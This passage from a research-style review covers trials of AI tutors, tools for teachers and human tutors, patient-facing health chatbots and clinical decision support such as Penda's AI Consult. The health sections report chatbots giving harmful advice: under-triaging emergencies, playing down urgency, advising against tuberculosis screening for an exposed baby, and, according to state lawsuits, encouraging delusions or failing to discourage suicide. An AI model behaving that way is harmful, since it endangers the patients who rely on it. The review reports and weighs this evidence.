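| Khanmigo, Tennessee, second year | Remedial sessions, often with other software | 11 hours in a school year | 0.08 SD |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Ordinary mathematics lessons | 15 hours in about eight weeks | 0.26 SD |
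| Copilot, Nigeria | Nothing extra | About 13 hours in six weeks | 0.24 SD in English |
| Rori, Ghana | Ordinary lessons and study periods | Up to an hour a week for about seven months | 0.36 SD |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies scale their results. Oreopoulos and Low divide the gain by the standard deviation of scores among all pupils in their schools, while the African trials divide it by the standard deviation among pupils in the trial. Scores vary less among pupils in remedial sessions than across a whole school, so dividing by the remedial pupils' own standard deviation gives a larger second-year effect in Tennessee, 0.116 SD.

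Hours of use explain more of the gap between the African and Tennessee results. Dividing each effect by the average hours of use gives 0.011 SD per hour in Tennessee, 0.017 in Sierra Leone and 0.018 in Nigeria. These figures are close, given that the interval for Sierra Leone alone runs from 0.002 to 0.031. The comparison favours Khanmigo because it uses the better of the two Tennessee years, but it suggests that much of the African advantage came from pupils using the tutors for more hours in two months than the Tennessee pupils did in a year.

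The tests' narrow scope probably matters less, because the Nigerian pupils did nearly as well on their schools' own exam as on the researchers' English questions.

Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation, because pupils in Sierra Leone rushed to lessons that gave many of them a rare chance to use a tablet. Their interest did not fade during the trial, and they exchanged more messages with Gemini in the seventh week than in any earlier week, but the trial lasted only two months. In Tennessee, weekly practice among pupils still in the sessions rose from 42 to 48 minutes during the second year, while the number of chats stayed flat.

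Teachers directed the work closely in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, which probably helps explain why pupils used the tools so much. It cannot be the whole explanation, because teachers in Ghana only dealt with technical problems, while Tennessee had an adult in every session. A simpler difference is that pupils in all three African trials could not do the work without talking to the AI. In Tennessee, pupils could do every Khan Academy exercise without opening a conversation, and they mostly did.

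The alternatives were also weaker in Africa. An hour with Gemini replaced an hour of lessons from which pupils were apparently learning very little, and an hour with Copilot replaced nothing, whereas an hour on Khan Academy replaced other remedial work. The older software in India, which had no LLM, raised scores by about as much as the AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria. The African results are therefore good evidence that a well-organised programme with an AI tutor beats what those pupils would otherwise have had, but much weaker evidence that the AI was responsible, because none of the three trials gave the comparison pupils ordinary practice software for the same number of hours. The NUMI experiment did make that comparison, but only for a single lesson.

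## AI that helps teachers and human tutors

Pupils in Tennessee mostly didn't talk to their AI tutor, even when its chat window opened by itself. An alternative is to give the AI to the adult who teaches them. Pupils still deal with a person, who can notice that they are bored or insist that they try again, and the AI supplies some of the skill the adult lacks. A school still has to pay the adult, so this approach can make tutoring better or somewhat cheaper, but not free.

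### Suggestions during a chat

For *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) worked with FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors teach by text chat. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutors often sent a stock reply such as "Please try again" or gave the answer.

Tutor CoPilot adds a button to the tutor's screen. When the tutor presses it, the software replaces names with placeholders and sends GPT-4 the lesson topic and the last ten messages. The tutor then sees three possible replies, each based on a different strategy, such as giving a hint, showing a worked example or asking a simpler question. She can send one, edit it, ask for a new version or choose another strategy. The pupil never sees the tool. The instructions to GPT-4 draw on earlier research in which experienced teachers thought aloud about how to respond to pupils' mistakes.

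The trial ran for seven weeks in the spring of 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in mathematics. FEV Tutor matched each pupil with whichever tutor was free, so the researchers randomised the tutors. The same pupil could therefore have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in another.

Pupils had to pass a check called an exit ticket before moving on to the next topic. They passed in 66 per cent of sessions when the tutor had Tutor CoPilot and 62 per cent when the tutor did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. Among the third of tutors rated lowest by the company, the pass rate was 65 per cent with the tool and 56 per cent without it. The higher rate was about level with that of the best-rated tutors who lacked the tool. Among the least experienced third, the pass rate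 was 68 per cent with the tool and 61 per cent without it.

Having access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 points, and the researchers estimate that using it raised the rate by 14. This implies that tutors used it in only about 29 per cent of sessions (4 ÷ 14).

Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking, and they gave less generic praise. Only about 3 per cent of tutors' messages asked for an explanation, so the 10 per cent rise in the odds amounts to about 0.3 percentage points, not the 10 points that Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* mistakenly reports. A change that small probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for young children and needed simplifying.

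Wang and colleagues put the cost at $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least $4,800 per teacher for a coaching programme. They had planned to judge the tool mainly by a standardised test at the end of the year. But pupils had few sessions with it and kept switching between tutors, so the researchers turned to the exit tickets instead. They found no significant improvement on the test. They project that a full year of tutoring, with 30 sessions, would produce this gain:

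30 × 0.04 × 0.02 SD = 0.024 SD

The 0.04 is the rise in the pass rate, and the 0.02 is the extra test score associated with each exit ticket passed in an earlier year. The projection assumes that passing another ticket causes the higher score, but stronger pupils may both pass more tickets and score higher. Even so, the tool is so cheap that a tiny gain could justify it. If a tutor taught 20 pupils a year, the tool would cost $1 per pupil, or about $4 for each 0.1 SD of projected gain. The equivalent figure for Khan Academy with Khanmigo was $21, but that was based on a measured gain.

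### Drafts that a tutor approves

Google and Eedi gave the AI a larger role. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial in which LearnLM, a version of Gemini, drafted every message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

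The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint and 74 to get a chat with a tutor when they answered the first question of a unit wrongly. For each chat, the software randomly assigned the tutor either to write alone or to supervise LearnLM.

| Result after a wrong answer | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
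| At least one right answer before the unit ended | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second try is a weak test of learning because pupils who chatted had just worked through the same question with a tutor. The next unit is a better test because it covered a new topic, although pupils reached it on the same day. LearnLM led there by 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the supervised AI may have been no better than the tutors alone.

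The sample gives better evidence that the AI did no harm, because the lower end of the interval makes it unlikely that supervised drafts were much worse than a qualified teacher's own messages. But the comparison covers only 704 chats with at most 74 pupils, all in mathematics. Each pupil could have both kinds of chat, so the comparison can't show how a year of either would affect pupils. The figures for hints are less reliable, because the researchers counted a chat as a hint if the pupil cancelled it before it began.

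Tutors approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters, often to remove an emoji. Pace was the most common reason for intervening, accounting for 44 per cent of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. "Quite often the students just got frustrated," one tutor said. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone.

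The tutors later found five factual errors in the drafts and nothing harmful, but they looked only at drafts they had changed. The count therefore leaves out any mistake the supervisor missed at the time. A teacher checked every message and rewrote part or all of nearly one in four, yet Stanford SCALE takes the trial as a sign that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own.

That checking takes time. After the trial, six of the tutors tried both ways of working while six others played the pupils. A supervised chat lasted 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.9 minutes when the tutor wrote alone. But tutors could manage 3.5 supervised chats at once, against 2.3 of their own, so they got through more in an hour:

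supervised: 3.5 × 60 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 41 chats

alone: 2.3 × 60 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 35 chats

The cost of a chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86, based on the going rate of about £35 an hour for a British online tutor. This is a rough estimate from a few people acting out lessons, but it shows that computing cost less than half a penny per chat and the tutor's time made up the rest. As long as a person has to approve every message, cheaper AI can hardly lower the price further. Removing the person would cut nearly all of the cost, but Google and Eedi did not test that.

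Tutors may also learn from the AI they supervise. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of questioning or explaining from LearnLM. If they also used these in their own chats, the trial understates the difference the AI made.

### A general teaching tool in Turkey

Most teachers use AI away from their pupils. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, by publicanpolicy, cites a survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, in which three-quarters used AI to develop curriculum resources. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested a tool suited to such work in a chain of private schools in Turkey.

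The trial covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in grades 5 to 12 at 14 schools, over ten weeks in the spring of 2025. The researchers randomised whole subject departments, because colleagues in a department often share materials. Some departments carried on as usual. Teachers in the others got an hour's training and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and drew on Turkey's national curriculum. Some of these departments also got regular emails encouraging them to use it. The chatbot had ready-made settings for planning, homework, exams, feedback and pupils' misconceptions.

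Pupils whose teachers had the chatbot found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a median pupil to about the 46th percentile. The drop was larger where teachers already used AI heavily. Nobody told the pupils that their teachers had the tool, as Walker and colleagues point out, so dislike of the idea of AI is unlikely to explain the drop.

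Average scores on external exams did not change, but the researchers also separately analysed results for teachers whose classes had been doing worse than others in the same department. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that the tool lowered exam scores by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD among these teachers' pupils. Pupils of the stronger teachers suffered no clear harm and may have gained slightly.

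The exam was too easy for many pupils, so their scores bunched near the top, which makes differences harder to measure. The researchers measured motivation and confidence only at the end, so those comparisons depend on random assignment having made the groups alike at the start. Teachers without the chatbot were free to use other AI. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that Sungu thinks the trial may therefore understate the risk of relying on AI.

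### Why weaker tutors gained and weaker teachers lost

The two tools required very different amounts of judgement. A tutor with Tutor CoPilot picks one of three short replies to a mistake she has just seen, and she can see from the pupil's next message whether it worked. A teacher who asks for lecture notes or an exam gets pages of text to check against the curriculum and the needs of thirty pupils. A weak teacher may be unable to tell whether the material is good, a difficulty that also arises when clinicians use advice from AI.

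Usage records from Turkey fit this explanation. About 66 per cent of teachers' conversations with the chatbot produced materials, homework, tests, syllabuses or reports, and only 16 per cent dealt with things like misconceptions or feedback. The median conversation contained two requests, so teachers seem to have accepted the chatbot's output with little revision, though they could have edited it elsewhere. Sungu suspects strong teachers treat the output as a first draft while weak ones use it unchanged. He also thinks teachers who rely on it lose their "personal voice", which could explain the fall in motivation. But his team did not watch lessons or examine the materials, so neither idea has direct support.

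What the AI replaced probably matters as well. A suggested question is an obvious improvement on "Please try again", but in Turkey the AI's worksheet may have replaced one that a teacher had written for her own class.

The results for Tutor CoPilot and the Turkish chatbot also differ less than they first appear to. Neither tool changed average scores on standardised tests. Tutor CoPilot helped pupils do better on a check of the topic they had just studied, but pupils didn't rate their tutors more highly when the tutors had access to it. The harm to scores in Turkey appeared in only one subgroup, and subgroup estimates are less reliable than those for a whole trial.

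An early result from Colombia suggests that planning lessons with AI need not do harm. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports on an ongoing study of ShaIA, a tool that helps mathematics teachers plan lessons for mixed-ability classes in state secondary schools in poor areas of Bogotá. The teachers also get training. After about three months, pupils in schools with the tool scored roughly 0.2 SD higher. However, this comparison covers only 29 of the study's 158 schools. The researchers did not choose those 29 at random, and some schools had swapped groups after the original draw. If the final results agree, the tool's structure and the training may matter more than whether AI writes the plan. In the Sierra Leone trial, too, trained teachers followed a set pattern for each lesson.

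### Time saved on planning and feedback

The best evidence on planning time comes from a 2024 trial in England by Roy and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues summarise. It involved 259 science teachers at 68 schools. Those with ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 25 minutes a week less on preparing lessons, a saving of 31 per cent. Over a 39-week school year, that would come to about 16 hours. The teachers used ChatGPT mainly to write questions and quizzes, and the researchers detected no loss of quality in the lesson plans. Sungu, who uses AI in his university teaching, says he spends as much time correcting its examples and numbers as it saves him.

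AI has so far helped teachers give more feedback in the same time. In an economics course at an American university, 11 teaching assistants marked essays by 354 students, with or without suggested comments from an AI. With the suggestions, they gave nearly twice as much feedback, and better feedback, without taking longer. Students who received this feedback improved their essays more when revising, but did not do significantly better on a later test.

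Teachers could save more time by letting the AI write the feedback. In a German trial with 391 pupils in grades 10 and 11, comments from GPT-4 and from teachers led to similar revisions and similar later writing. In a Brazilian trial of an older system, with about 19,000 pupils, automated feedback improved essays. Adding human markers did not improve them further, although pupils thought it made the feedback better.

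The time AI saves teachers helps students only if teachers spend it on them. J-PAL describes an AI tool for marking essays that reduced teachers' workload and gave them more one-to-one time with students. Education Week (2025) reported on an American survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 55 per cent of teachers said AI had given them more time to deal directly with students. But 71 per cent said students' use of AI had given them extra work, because they had to judge whether students had done their assignments themselves.

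## Patients who ask an AI for advice

About a third of American adults ask AI chatbots about their health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 34 per cent did in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, and a February and March poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) found 32 per cent. Health professionals and search engines are still more widely used. In KFF's poll, 80 per cent of adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year and 68 per cent had used a search engine. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day.

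Many patients who ask an AI for advice already have a doctor. Pew found that 25 per cent of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, but almost as many use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis (22 per cent) or to understand lab results (20 per cent). Only 15 per cent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the decision where bad advice could do the most harm.

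Nearly two-thirds of users in KFF's poll said a major reason they asked an AI was to get a quick answer. About one in five said they could not afford to see a provider, and about as many said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, a third gave cost as a major reason. The people Gates had in mind, who would otherwise go without advice, are therefore a large minority of American users.

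Data from poorer countries are scarcer. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Requests for general information were the most common in every country, and about a third of the conversations concerned symptoms or an existing condition. In three of the four countries, women asked on behalf of a child or other dependant much more often than men did. In Nigeria, such questions made up 11 per cent of women's health conversations and 1 per cent of men's.

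### From a symptom to a decision

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, uses the message "I feel dizzy" as an example because the right advice depends on what the message leaves out. A patient who has only missed a meal and soon recovers may just need to eat and rest, but one who also has weakness on one side may be having a stroke and needs an ambulance. A patient might not mention a weak arm if she thinks she just slept on it.

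Patients may leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague worry and a question that a model can answer well. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 participants worried that they would forget something else important if they began with their most serious symptom.

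The model can now ask a question or give an answer. For a message this vague, *CARE-Bench* suggests a few well-chosen questions and a brief safety warning. If the model asks about weakness on one side, the woman will probably mention her arm. A long reply that mixes advice to rest, a list of emergencies and some questions may contain the right advice, but she may read only the first line and miss it. Even if she finds it, she may decide to finish her shift before calling anyone.

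### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the whole exchange between person and AI with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They worked with doctors to write ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants imagined that a case was happening to them at home, then said what might be wrong and what they should do, such as call an ambulance or see a GP. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

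When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Accuracy dropped much more for identifying conditions than for choosing what to do. The models alone could identify the condition almost every time, but participants using them usually didn't. The models alone chose the wrong action in about 44 cases out of 100, and people using them did so in at least 56. Perfect communication between people and models would have prevented only about a fifth of those wrong decisions. To prevent the rest, the models would have needed to judge urgency better.

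Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. They found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information.

Bean and colleagues found that the models' answers changed dramatically depending on whether participants said that a headache had developed "suddenly". One case, described in University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, was a young man with a severe headache after a night out with friends. That could easily be a hangover, but a severe headache that begins suddenly can be a sign of bleeding on the brain. Someone summarising the case could leave out "suddenly" without realising that it was the most important word. The models also often mixed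 good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

Bean and colleagues also found that two cheaper tests, multiple-choice medical questions and conversations with simulated patients, did not predict these failures. A high score on a test like HealthBench is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will help the public, even if the test measures the model's medical knowledge well.

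### Does the result still hold?

All three models date from 2024. Today's best models do far better on medical tests and would probably choose the right action in more than 56 per cent of the Oxford cases. OpenAI reports that its newer models are more likely to ask for context they need before answering, which should help with missing information. But even with a better model, users may still not read the whole reply or follow its advice.

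The cases were also invented, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants. A woman with a real headache knows how it began, can answer further questions and has a strong reason to keep asking. However, she may be in pain or frightened, and nobody has written out her symptoms in clear English.

Another objection is that the control group could search the web, so the trial did not compare using a chatbot with having no information. Web search is still a fair comparison for most people, because someone who can open a chatbot can usually open a search engine.

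*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that ran on Gemini, using real symptoms rather than invented cases. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to it. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned each user one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked a series of questions before listing possible diagnoses.

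The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 of the participants reported having received from a health professional. The versions that asked questions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and they included the right diagnosis among their first five suggestions in roughly three-quarters of cases. A standard list of doctors' questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was already old, so instructing a chatbot to ask questions before it answers may recover much of the information lost in the Oxford trial.

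The AI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, and the comparison leaves out people who never saw a professional. More importantly, Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the AI's lists, not of users' decisions. They had no group without AI, so the study can't show whether the AI helped anyone make a better choice.

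### A chatbot before the appointment

In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) began a month-long trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, where consultations last about nine minutes. When patients booked online, usually about a day ahead, the hospital offered a randomly chosen half of them a medical chatbot. The comparison between the two halves covers 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors.

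Patients used the chatbot before only 17 per cent of the visits for which they had been offered it. Even so, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the effect of using it on prescriptions was

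4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

That is a very large effect for a short chat, and it shows that patients can bring an AI's advice to a consultation and change what the doctor does.

It is less clear that the change was good for patients. The chatbot attached a warning to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects developers' fear of legal liability. A company might be blamed if a patient had a bad reaction to a recommended drug, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so the caution about drugs may have done good there, but it could do harm where patients get too few antibiotics.

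Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the result is only marginally significant, and some patients may have sought care elsewhere. In a survey that only 13 per cent of patients answered, those offered the chatbot also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice. The doctors found that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly.

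Neither the Fitbit study nor the Sichuan trial repeats the Oxford comparison with a current model, so neither shows that the gap between chatbots' medical knowledge and their users' decisions has closed.

### Recognising an emergency

Triage means deciding how urgent a problem is and where the patient should go. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a structured set of cases to test triage by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that the product under-triaged 52 per cent of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Under-triage includes suggesting an appointment tomorrow to someone who needs an ambulance, as well as telling them to stay at home.

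This is a poor result for a product that people consult mostly when clinics are closed. But the test predates the July 2026 launch of Health in ChatGPT across the United States, and its method may explain part of the failure. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often models seem to fail. For example, a model that must pick one option from a list can't ask for the information it needs to choose correctly. Google's study in Boston can't resolve the dispute because it excluded emergencies.

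A developer could reduce under-triage by making the chatbot more cautious, but that would send more people to hospital unnecessarily. If 10,000 people asked about symptoms and 100 of them had an emergency, the chatbot would under-triage 52 of those emergencies at the rate in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test. If extra caution halved that number but also sent 3 per cent of the other 9,900 people to hospital, the chatbot would recognise 26 more emergencies and cause 297 unnecessary visits, or about 11 for each additional emergency recognised. Many people in a city with a hospital nearby would accept that, but the choice is harder for a family that would have to travel for a day and borrow the fare.

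### What ChatGPT tells people

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also tried to measure how safe ChatGPT's answers were in the conversations they collected. They had another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each reply from 1 to 7, and gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. They counted a score of 3 or less as high-risk.

By this measure, between 21 and 26 per cent of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The rate was 8 to 12 per cent for general information and 33 to 48 per cent for questions about symptoms or existing conditions. One of the researchers then read 128 of the high-risk conversations. Nearly half contained incorrect or harmful advice, and in 44 per cent the AI failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed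 to the disease.

Some advice was dangerous only because of the recipient's circumstances. An exercise plan may be fine for a healthy adult but not for someone recovering from surgery. When the researchers gave Gemini the health information that users had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. This analysis covers only users with such a history, whose conversations were riskier to begin with. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, ChatGPT often used personal information to adapt its tone and content without adding the warnings the person needed.

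The high-risk share rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise seems to contradict OpenAI's test results, but the scoring method may partly explain it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models refuse fewer questions and hold longer conversations. Because each conversation is scored by its worst reply, a longer one has more chances to be rated high-risk.

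These figures are a warning sign, but they don't measure how often users were harmed. No doctor checked the scores, and nobody followed up with the users to find out what they did or whether they got worse. The researchers also didn't score the advice the same people might have got from a relative, a pharmacist or a website.

### Whether people stay away from the doctor

In KFF's poll, 58 per cent of people who had asked an AI about their physical health said they later saw a health professional. For mental health, the figure was 42 per cent. Some of the others presumably had minor problems and would not have seen one even without the AI's advice.

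Gallup asked more than 5,500 American adults a more direct question in late 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14 per cent of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its advice had led them to skip a visit. They project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. Only a quarter of American adults, about 67 million people, had ever used AI for health information, and 14 per cent of that number is about 9 million.

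A skipped visit isn't necessarily a bad outcome. Nineteen per cent of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22 per cent said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. Eleven per cent of recent users said an AI had given them advice they thought was unsafe, but this figure leaves out unsafe advice that users didn't recognise as unsafe.

Records of what patients did would be better evidence. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice relied largely on stated intentions. The Sichuan trial is an exception, and it found that patients offered the chatbot were no less likely to attend their appointments. Those patients had already decided to see a doctor, though, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects people still deciding whether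 to book. Cheng (2026), on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a more encouraging study by Cotte and colleagues, in which an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of healthcare.

### Reported rescues and alleged harms

OpenAI publishes accounts of people whom ChatGPT has helped. In one, Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco, asked about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family thought her mother was tired. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, so her mother measured her blood pressure, found that it was high and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95 per cent of the vision in that eye. Santoso had supplied the symptoms, the earlier advice and the background, which is much of what participants in the Oxford trial left out.

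Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI presented it as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Another lawsuit, filed in July the day before Health in ChatGPT launched, sought to block the product, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

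OpenAI chooses which successes to publicize, and lawyers present their clients' worst experiences, so neither kind of story shows how often ChatGPT helps or harms people. With hundreds of millions of users, there would be many stories of both kinds even if ChatGPT made no difference on average.

### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot's advice helps or harms someone depends partly on what they would have done without it. A man who would have seen a good doctor that afternoon, but stays at home because a chatbot reassured him, misses an examination. If he would otherwise have searched the web, the Oxford trial suggests that he would do about as well either way, at least with the models of 2024. If he would have ignored the symptom, even a mediocre chatbot might help by telling him that it was serious.

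In Gallup's survey, 16 per cent of recent users said they had turned to AI because they could not get access to a provider, and 14 per cent because they could not pay for a visit. These groups probably overlap, and each is about the same size as the 14 per cent who skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. This rough comparison suggests that in the United States the people with most to gain from AI advice do not clearly outnumber those who skipped a visit because of it.

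The balance then depends on how well the chatbot recognises serious illness. Take 1,000 recent users, of whom 160 have no access to a provider and 140 skip a visit. Suppose that 5 per cent of the first group, or eight people, are seriously ill. If the chatbot persuades half of them to find care they would not otherwise have sought, four people benefit. If 5 per cent of those who skipped a visit were also seriously ill, seven people would be worse off. But if the chatbot recognised serious illness well enough that only 1 per cent of those who skipped a visit were seriously ill, only one or two would be worse off. These rates are invented, and no study has yet measured the real ones.

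In places with few doctors, more people have no doctor's advice to give up, which makes the case for free AI advice stronger. Good advice is also different there. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count a missing referral as a danger and argue that it does the most harm where clinicians are hard to reach. They are right about patients who could get to a clinic with some effort, but a mother who lives a day's journey from the nearest nurse can't act on "see a doctor" every time her child has a fever. She needs to know which signs would justify the journey and what to do until then. A chatbot that reliably told her this would be valuable even if it were much worse than a doctor, but the tests of emergency recognition don't yet show that she could rely on one.

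## AI that assists clinicians

In the Oxford trial, members of the public did much worse with a model than the model did alone, and the same can happen with doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only their usual reference sources, a gap well within the margin of error. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

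Health workers with less training might gain more. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria answer health questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians and patients rated the ChatGPT-assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that LLMs could improve front-line care.

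All of these tests assess only written answers. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned a study closer to real care. They would record about 800 consultations between Rwandan community health workers and their patients, then check whether a model working from the transcripts would make better referral decisions. In Kenya, clinicians already use a model's advice while the patient is in the room.

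### Green, yellow and red

Penda Health, which runs the clinics in Agweyu and colleagues' trial, calls its system AI Consult. In the first version, from February 2024, a clinical officer had to click a button to get advice, and often didn't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it in January 2025, which needs no click.

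The officer types notes into the electronic record as usual. Each time she finishes one of five parts (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs), the software sends the model what she has written so far, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour (green, yellow or red), a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Hidden instructions give it a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, but she decides whether to act on it.

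Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for a red alert was just as important, because officers start to ignore alerts that appear too often. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the system at first flagged a child's record if it had no blood pressure reading, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

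Korom and colleagues reproduce the record of a 17-month-old with diarrhoea that had begun that morning. The stool was watery, with mucus but no blood, and the child was still breastfeeding and not dehydrated. The laboratory found no parasites. The clinical officer diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some gut parasites.

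This produced a red alert. According to the alert, metronidazole does not help in simple gastroenteritis without a parasite, so the child would take an antibiotic unnecessarily. Its recommendations were to drop the drug, continue with the salts and zinc, and teach the mother the signs of dehydration. The officer deleted the metronidazole and noted how much rehydration solution to give after each loose stool.

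The model can't examine anyone, so the alert depended on the officer typing in the laboratory result. The alert probably improved the child's treatment. But most children with mild diarrhoea recover within days, whether or not they take metronidazole, so someone who phoned the mother two weeks later would probably have heard the same answer with or without the alert.

### Fewer errors in the notes

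Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, analysed 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI.

In the main part of the study, from March onwards, the panel found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Calculating from the published figures gives about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with AI and 35 without, and about 50 treatment errors with AI and 57 without. Reviewers still judged that about half of the visits with AI contained a treatment error.

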